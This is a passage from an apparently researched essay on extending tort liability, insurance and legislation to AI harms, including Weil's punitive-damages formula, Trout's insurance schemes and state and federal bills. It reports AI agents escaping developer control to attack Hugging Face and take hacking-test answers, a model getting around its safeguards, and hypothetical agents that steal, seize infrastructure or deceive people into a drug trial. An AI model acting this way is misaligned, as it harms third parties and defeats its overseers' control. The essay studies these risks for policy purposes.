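Ramakrishnan warned that liability could discourage testing because the results can become evidence, as a warning from Google's researchers did in Garcia's suit. Mills suggests that OpenAI's reports of misbehaving models, including one that got around its safeguards, may weaken the company's defence against California. Insurers can make the problem worse. Trout notes that critics have documented insurers encouraging customers to avoid liability by hiding information, as when lawyers keep any mention of missing safeguards out of reports on cyberattacks.

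There are some signs that the risk of being sued has made OpenAI disclose less. By mid-October, it had published far fewer cases of misbehaving agents than the number of losses of control that California says it admitted to. But companies dislike publicising their failures anyway, and OpenAI might have published no more even if nobody could sue it.

Lawsuits have not stopped OpenAI from disclosing problems, however. It disclosed four further cases in October, within three weeks of the nonprofit's suit over Hugging Face and California's subpoena, and then invited in outsiders who might find more. Some of this openness may come from legal pressure, since California requires developers to report critical incidents and a company accused of hiding problems looks better if it discloses them. Outsiders cannot see whether a developer has decided not to run a test, so the evidence on disclosure is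 better than the evidence on testing.

Liability rules can affect whether developers monitor their AI agents. Suppose a developer's agents do $40 million of harm a year, but victims can trace only a quarter of it to the developer, which pays $10 million. Better monitoring would halve the harm, but every victim could then use the logs to prove a claim, so the developer would pay $20 million and saves money by not monitoring. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites a possible solution from the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen, who argues in work on corporate crime that a company's liability should depend on how much it invests in monitoring and policing itself. If courts made a developer that monitored properly pay for only 40% of the harm, it would owe $8 million and would prefer to monitor, but its victims would not be fully compensated. Yao proposes holding missing records against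 the company instead. If a court presumed that a developer without proper monitoring had caused all $40 million of harm, monitoring would save the developer $20 million and victims would still receive full compensation.

Liability to investors encourages companies to disclose risks. Under American securities law, a company that leaves an important fact out of its filing for a public share sale can owe damages to people who bought the shares, even if it was not careless. This gives Anthropic a strong reason to tell investors that its models could cause a catastrophe and that its insurance might not cover one, though it can do so in general terms. Its filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz complains that it plays down the danger and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem.

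## Proposals to extend liability to catastrophic harm

Damages give a developer no reason to consider harm beyond what it can pay for, so several scholars have proposed ways to charge developers for that harm in advance or to make other parties share the cost.

### Weil's three changes to the law

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes combining strict liability, compulsory insurance and a new kind of punitive damages. Weil was still presenting this combination in February 2026 (Harvard College, 2026).

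*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes that courts apply strict liability by treating the training and deployment of advanced models as abnormally dangerous. Weil argues that negligence only pushes developers to adopt well-established precautions, while strict liability also rewards them for discovering new ones. On innovation, he argues that strict liability discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. It could also discourage worthwhile projects if the developer pays for all the harm while the public gets many of the benefits, a problem Weil would address by subsidising useful AI directly.

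The insurance requirement would grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. For training, it would depend on the capabilities the developer expected, and for release, on those found in testing. A developer could not release a model unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough money to cover it alone. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil explains that the requirement is meant for developers who underrate the danger. A company that never expects to owe damages won't worry about them, but it would have to pay its insurer from the start.

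Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned that insurance probably won't work alone. It depends on liability, because an insurer has little to charge for if nobody can sue its customer.

The punitive damages are meant for harm too large to insure. If a model caused a small harm in a way that suggested it could have caused a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the risk it had taken as well as for the harm. Weil told the AXRP podcast that current policies cover at most about $10 billion. He would set a low threshold for what counts as uninsurable and raise it for any developer that proved it could buy more cover.

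Some states, including California and New York, do not let companies insure against punitive damages for their own conduct. Insurers there would have no reason to charge for more than the ordinary compensation owed after a near miss, so a legislature that wanted premiums to reflect catastrophic risk would also have to change that rule.

### The formula

Weil calculates each plaintiff's punitive damages as

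*S = N × (Cₚ ÷ Cₜ) × (Eₚ ÷ Eₐ)*

- *S* is the amount of punitive damages this plaintiff receives.
- *N* is the expected uninsurable harm from the developer's conduct, meaning the probability of each possible catastrophe multiplied by its size, all added together.
- *Cₚ* is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- *Cₜ* is the total compensable harm that the conduct could be expected to cause.
- *Eₚ* is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury.
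- *Eₐ* is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

Elasticity measures how much precautions against a small harm also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. If precautions that halved the plaintiff's expected harm also halved the uninsurable risk, the elasticity would be 1. If they cut the uninsurable risk by 10%, it would be 0.2. Dividing by the average elasticity gives more money to plaintiffs whose injuries are closely connected to the catastrophic risk.

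In an invented example, releasing an agent creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, so *N* is $1 billion. The agent's expected ordinary harm is $20 million. Half of this comes from breaking into other companies' computers, with an elasticity of 0.8, and half from bugs it leaves in software, with an elasticity of 0.2, so the average elasticity is 0.5.

| | Victim of a break-in | Victim of a bug |
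|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | $1 million | $1 million |
| Share of expected compensable harm (*Cₚ ÷ Cₜ*) | 1/20 | 1/20 |
| Relative elasticity (*Eₚ ÷ Eₐ*) | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Punitive damages | $80 million | $20 million |

If ten victims of each kind sued and won, the developer would pay $1 billion in punitive damages, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe.

Calculating *N* for a deadly catastrophe is difficult because, in almost every state, nobody can sue for the value of a dead person's life to that person. Relatives can sue for what they lost, and the estate can sue for what the person suffered before dying. Weil points out that these rules, taken literally, would award no damages for a quick and painless human extinction. He doubts that a court would go that far, but he would change the wrongful death statutes.

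### A misuse near miss and the Hugging Face attack

Suppose a man uses a model's advice to make a dangerous pathogen, and it infects a dozen of his neighbours before doctors contain it. The developer had left out a filter that its competitors used on such requests. The filter would probably have prevented the infections and reduced the risk of an epidemic by a similar proportion. The elasticity is therefore high, so the neighbours would receive large punitive damages. If someone else used the same model to write fraudulent emails, his victims would receive much less relative to their losses, because precautions against fraud do little to prevent epidemics. *N* would include only the danger that the developer's conduct had added, so it would be small if the man could easily have found the same advice elsewhere.

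The Hugging Face attack is a plausible near miss involving misalignment. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) called the reported data loss "fairly benign" because the agents had taken answers to a hacking test. Compensation for that loss would be small, but a jury might conclude that hundreds of agents cooperating outside their developer's control could have done far more damage.

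The jury would have to estimate the risk as a reasonable person at OpenAI would have seen it before the attack, given that one of the company's teams had noticed agents going online in May. OpenAI could answer that the agents' only goal was to pass a test. Weil accepts that a developer might have created little risk if it was justifiably confident that its model had such narrow goals, but he doubts many developers could show this.

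The elasticity would depend on the precaution. Telling the agents more clearly how OpenAI would grade them might have prevented this attack without making a worse escape much less likely. Better monitoring would have reduced both risks, which supports a higher elasticity.

Hugging Face or another company the agents broke into would have to bring the claim, because only a plaintiff with a claim for its own loss can recover punitive damages. If victims accounting for half of the expected compensable harm never sued, OpenAI would pay only about half of *N*. California also allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, so careless testing would rarely be enough under current law.

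### What the Constitution allows

Weil would drop the requirement of malice or recklessness for punitive damages. He argues that they should apply wherever compensation alone deters too little, which can be true even when a developer was merely careless. He thinks state courts could make this change but doubts they will. He has more hope for legislation, though he admits that legislative reforms of tort law have almost always made it harder to sue.

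A state that made the change would still face limits under the US Constitution's Due Process Clause. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a Utah couple had sued their insurer because its refusal to settle a claim over a car crash exposed them to a judgment far above their policy limit. They won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court overturned the punitive award, saying that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. It allowed exceptions, such as for an especially outrageous act that causes only a small financial loss. Utah's highest court then reduced the punitive award to about $9 million.

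Weil's own example far exceeds a nine-to-one ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. He imagines an AI system that deceives and coerces people into joining a trial of a risky drug, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. A jury finds that deploying the system also created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion, so each of the 100 receives $20 million in punitive damages, 200 times their compensation. At nine times compensation, each would receive $900,000, and the developer would pay $90 million in punitive damages, 4.5% of what Weil intends.

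*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) may be an even bigger obstacle. An Oregon jury had awarded a smoker's widow $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people who are not part of the case, though it may consider their harm when judging how bad the conduct was. The Court added that the potential harm it had considered in earlier cases was potential harm to the plaintiff, whereas nearly all of *N* is potential harm to other people.

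An earlier case, *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), gives Weil some support. The Supreme Court upheld punitive damages of $10 million on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But that scheme was deliberate, and the potential victim was the party seeking damages.

Weil replies that a statute would tell companies in advance what they might owe, which would meet part of the Court's concern about fair notice. *Philip Morris* also arguably applies less well to a catastrophe that never happened. One of the Court's reasons was that a defendant cannot raise defences, such as that a particular smoker knew the danger, against victims who are not in court, and a hypothetical catastrophe has no such victims. Still, I do not expect current case law to allow awards as large as the formula requires.

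A legislature might avoid some of the difficulty with punitive damages by having the state collect the money as a civil fine. Courts would then ask whether the fine was grossly disproportionate to the offence, instead of comparing it with one plaintiff's loss. Weil already suggests sending part of the punitive damages to a fund for AI safety.

### Whether juries could estimate the risk

In a 2024 paper, Trout objects that courts' estimates of catastrophic risk would be ad hoc and vary widely, and so would give developers little guidance about what to fix. A developer might therefore consider spending on good lawyers a safer investment than spending on safety research.

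Experts could disagree enormously. Suppose one puts the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million. *N* is then $10 billion by the first estimate and $10 million by the second. A jury could average the two amounts and get about $5 billion, or take their geometric mean and get about $316 million, and neither method is obviously wrong.

Weil replies that juries need not be accurate, as long as they do not consistently err in one direction, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. He also argues that regulators must estimate the same risks, at least implicitly, before anything has gone wrong. A jury would know how the model had failed and could hear from experts who had tested it.

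The comparison with regulators is fair, but errors in juries' estimates may not cancel out. A developer can pay no more than it has, which limits the effect of estimates that are too high but not of those that are too low. Random errors could therefore lower the developer's expected payment.

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed limiting juries' discretion with a checklist of dangerous features and a fixed formula that raises damages for each one present. Weil thinks the features are too vague to check off and that weighting them equally is arbitrary. He would welcome a better formula based on things a jury could measure, but he doesn't think anyone has one yet.

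### Catastrophes without a near miss

Weil concedes that his scheme works poorly if smaller harms are unlikely to precede a catastrophe. He expects some warning incidents, because a misaligned model may pursue short-sighted goals openly, or may try to seize control and fail. He adds that the scheme can work even if no such incident happens, as long as developers expect that one probably will.

For a developer to pay *N* on average, the award after a near miss must equal *N* divided by the chance of a near miss. The formula requires this because *Cₜ* is an expected amount, which shrinks as near misses become rarer. If *N* is $1 billion and the chance of a near miss is 10%, the award would be $10 billion. If the chance is 0.1%, the award would be $1 trillion, which a developer with $500 billion could not pay.

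That developer could pay the full award only if a near miss was at least 20 times as likely as the $10 trillion catastrophe, since the catastrophe would cost 20 times the developer's assets. Extinction would require a much higher ratio. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so 8 billion deaths come to $80 quadrillion, and a near miss would have to be 160,000 times as likely as extinction. If a model had a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction, the chance of a near miss would have to be at least 16%. Weil's scheme would still give the developer some incentive below these thresholds, but less than the full harm would justify.

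Compulsory insurance helps a little, because the developer has to pay premiums even if nothing goes wrong. But the insurer can't lose more than the policy limit, so it has no reason to charge for harm above that limit.

Weil also accepts that liability would have little effect on a foreign developer with no assets in the country where the harm occurs, unless treaties let courts enforce one another's judgments. It would have little effect on governments either, since they can often claim immunity from lawsuits and respond more to politics than to damages.

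### Preventing the small incident instead of the large one

A developer could respond to Weil's scheme by eliminating the incidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the catastrophic risk. For example, it might train an agent not to steal small sums but leave unchanged whatever would make the agent seize control of a power grid if it could.

The formula is partly protected against this. In the invented example, if the developer halved its agent's ordinary harm without reducing the chance of a catastrophe, *Cₜ* would fall from $20 million to $10 million. Each remaining victim's punitive damages would double, and the developer would still expect to pay $1 billion. It could save money only by reducing *N* or by preventing all the small harms.

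Weil recognises the remaining danger and therefore argues that courts should weight elasticity heavily. This helps direct the money to the right plaintiffs but does not solve the problem by itself. The formula uses relative elasticity, so if every small harm had an elasticity of 0.1, every plaintiff's ratio would be 1 and the total would not change. And a developer that prevented all the small incidents would have no plaintiffs to pay, whatever the elasticities.

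Hiding incidents would also become more profitable. A developer that now saves $100,000 by hiding from a victim that its agent was responsible would save more than $20 million under the figures in Weil's drug trial example. Courts would need strong record-keeping rules, such as Yao's proposal to hold missing logs against the company.

### Trout's state insurer

In the same 2024 paper, Trout proposes charging developers before any harm occurs. Under his AI Disaster Insurance Program, anyone training a model above a certain level of computing power would pay the government a fee for each training run, based on its risk. A run with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe would carry a $1 billion fee. The scheme would therefore not depend on a near miss happening first or on courts surviving a catastrophe. It would cover both misuse and misalignment, because the fee would depend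 on the chance of a disaster and not on whether anyone intended it.

The government would estimate how bad each disaster would be, and experts, including developers, would estimate how likely it was in a yearly survey. To encourage honesty, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will answer, and the program pays extra for answers that prove more common than the group predicted. People tend to think their own view is more widely shared than others think it is, so an expert can usually expect to earn the most by reporting that view honestly.

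A developer would still want to understate the risk to reduce its fee. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee, or paying enough for honest answers to make lying not worthwhile. A more serious problem is that honest experts can all be wrong, and nobody would discover the error from how often catastrophes happen.

Weil has a different objection to taxing AI risk. He told AXRP that every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, but two models of the same size can pose very different dangers. He wants to tax misalignment rather than AI itself. Trout criticises the old federal fees for nuclear plants because they depended only on a plant's power output. His own fee would have a similar fault if it depended mainly on computing power, and it would reward careful developers only if the experts could distinguish them from careless ones.

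The fees would help pay for safety research through quadratic funding. The government would take the square root of each developer's contribution to a project, add these together and square the total to set the project's funding. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. The scheme favours research that many developers find useful, which is the kind they tend to underfund.

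### Trout's specialised mutual

By 2025, Trout was recommending private insurance. He would require the few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks, including biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure. They could not use a captive, which is an insurance company that a firm owns to cover only the firm's own risks.

Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to cover catastrophic AI harm. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few might sell coverage of a few hundred million dollars, for yearly premiums of 6% to 10% of the coverage limit, but that the market would probably fail for limits well above $500 million. He proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threatening to make the insurance industry form a joint pool if the developers do not. Developers could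 lend their engineers to the mutual, which would return any surplus to the developers.

Trout contrasts this with a broad requirement to carry about $100 million of insurance for all kinds of harm. Insurers would compete to sell these policies and wait to learn about the risk from claims, while the largest developers would use captives, which are insurers they own themselves. He expects such a requirement to do little for safety.

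Two billion dollars is only 0.02% of a $10 trillion catastrophe, so the mutual could not pay for harm on that scale. It would be useful because an organisation with money at stake would inspect developers before anything went wrong. The inspections could cover misuse and misalignment, including research that a jury would find hard to judge.

The mutual might also protect its owners from higher standards. Trout notes that because courts consider industry practice when judging negligence, an insurer that covers the whole industry can limit claims by keeping standards low. Such an insurer would help the worst developers catch up, but it would have less reason to fund research that raised the standard for everyone. He therefore prefers to combine compulsory insurance with strict liability.

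The government could also back private insurers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites the federal terrorism insurance programme, which gave insurers the confidence to sell terrorism cover again after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### Making competitors share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a frontier developer cannot pay all the damages it owes, the other frontier developers pay the rest. Riskier developers would owe larger shares. Friedman expects this to make developers monitor one another and share safety tools, since each would have money at stake in its rivals' mistakes. He also proposes an antitrust exemption so that they could cooperate.

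A developer might take more risks if its competitors had to help pay for the harm it caused. Friedman's simplest answer is to make competitors pay only once the responsible developer has nothing left. That developer would still lose as much as it does today, and the remaining cost would fall on companies that understand AI instead of on the victims. Friedman would consider exceptions where a bankruptcy might transfer dangerous technology to a worse owner.

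The scheme raises the limit on what victims can collect but does not remove it. Five developers with $500 billion each could pay at most $2.5 trillion, a quarter of the damages from a $10 trillion catastrophe. They could probably pay less if the catastrophe destroyed the value of the whole industry. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

Friedman suggests estimating a company's riskiness from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. That would be easy to administer, but a developer that spent heavily on alignment would owe as much as a careless rival of the same size. His scheme could cover both misuse and misalignment, but only where a court had already held the first developer liable. Plaintiffs would therefore still have to prove breach, which is difficult when nobody knows how to build a safer model.

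### Penalising AI agents themselves

The proposals so far try to change what developers do. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law will also need to give AI agents themselves reasons to behave well. They compare an AI agent to a Walmart employee who commits murder. The law punishes the employee directly because the employer often cannot foresee or prevent the crime. Similarly, even careful developers and users will not always know what an agent is planning.

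A penalty has to fall on whoever did the harm, which is difficult when an AI agent can copy itself, delegate to other models and disappear. Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. An agent could act for it only with a secure digital certificate, so every action would be traceable to the company and its owners.

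Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal. Agents running an A-corp would therefore want to avoid paying damages that used up its resources, and would share control only with agents that had the same goals. Arbel and colleagues claim only that capable agents will avoid sanctions that get in the way of their goals, not that agents are conscious.

The A-corp proposal mainly addresses misalignment. For misuse, an A-corp would help victims find the human behind an agent, but it would not deter a human who wanted to do harm. The proposal also does little about catastrophes, because an A-corp can lose only what it owns. An agent planning to seize power would have no reason to fear losing the company's assets if it expected to succeed, and if it expected to fail, it might wait.

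The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no assets a court could seize. They were running inside OpenAI, and OpenAI would have had to give them assets and make them act through certificates before any penalty could influence them. Escaped agents are also the least likely to use their certificates.

### Bills in state legislatures and Congress

Legislators have mostly tried to make ordinary claims easier to win.

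| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Misuse | Misalignment | Harm beyond what the developer can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island Senate Bill 358 | Stalled in committee in 2025 | No, if the user intended the harm | Yes | No |
| AI LEAD Act | Before the US Senate | Yes, if a defect contributed | Yes, if a defect caused the harm | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Not through its liability rule | Yes | Only through controls before harm occurs |
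| ARCH Act | Model text for state legislatures | Yes | Yes | Only if several developers built the model |

Of these proposals, the Rhode Island bill is the closest to a law written for misalignment. It would make the developer of an advanced model strictly liable for injuries to non-users if the model did something that would be a tort or a crime for a human. The rule would apply only if the user neither intended that conduct nor could reasonably have anticipated it. For example, if a user made a harmless request to make money and the agent emptied other people's bank accounts, the developer would be liable even if nobody knew how to build a safer agent. The rule would not cover the same theft if the user had ordered it.

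Judging the model's conduct by human standards also saves a court from examining how the model works. Lior similarly says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that a court can infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light, without studying the underlying data. But the bill doesn't require insurance or provide damages for near misses, so the limit on what a developer can pay would remain.

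Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let victims, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers over defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken promises. Its definition of harm includes financial loss, so it could help people whose bank accounts are emptied. Its design claims depend largely on whether a reasonable alternative design existed, so the bill would be more useful when a developer left out a filter than when a system was misaligned in a way that nobody can yet prevent. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

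In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

The draft SAFE AI Act combines liability with regulation. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The evaluators and the limits, unlike the liability rule, could reduce the risk of a catastrophe whose damages no developer could pay.

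The draft's liability rule and the Rhode Island bill would add liability for misalignment, while Ball would protect certified developers from liability for their customers' misuse. A legislature could do both, but developers would then have even more reason to describe every disputed case as misuse.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, is a model bill that any state could introduce. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for a catastrophe, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers could not argue in their defense that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. The bill is evidently meant to cover misuse, since a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2026) gives the example of a model helping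 with a bioweapon. A developer might still argue, however, that a terrorist's crime was the legal cause.

Under the bill, if several frontier developers contributed to a model, for instance because one built on another's weights, victims could collect the whole award from any of them. Developers that publish their weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The bill would also cancel contracts that make a developer's customers pay its damages, although in Tsoy's model the developer could still pass on some of the cost by raising its fees.

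The ARCH Act does not require insurance, so a single developer could still lose no more than it owned. Its thresholds also exclude most of the near misses that Weil's scheme depends on. OpenAI would owe nothing under the act for the Hugging Face attack unless a court found that the attack had significantly disrupted critical infrastructure.
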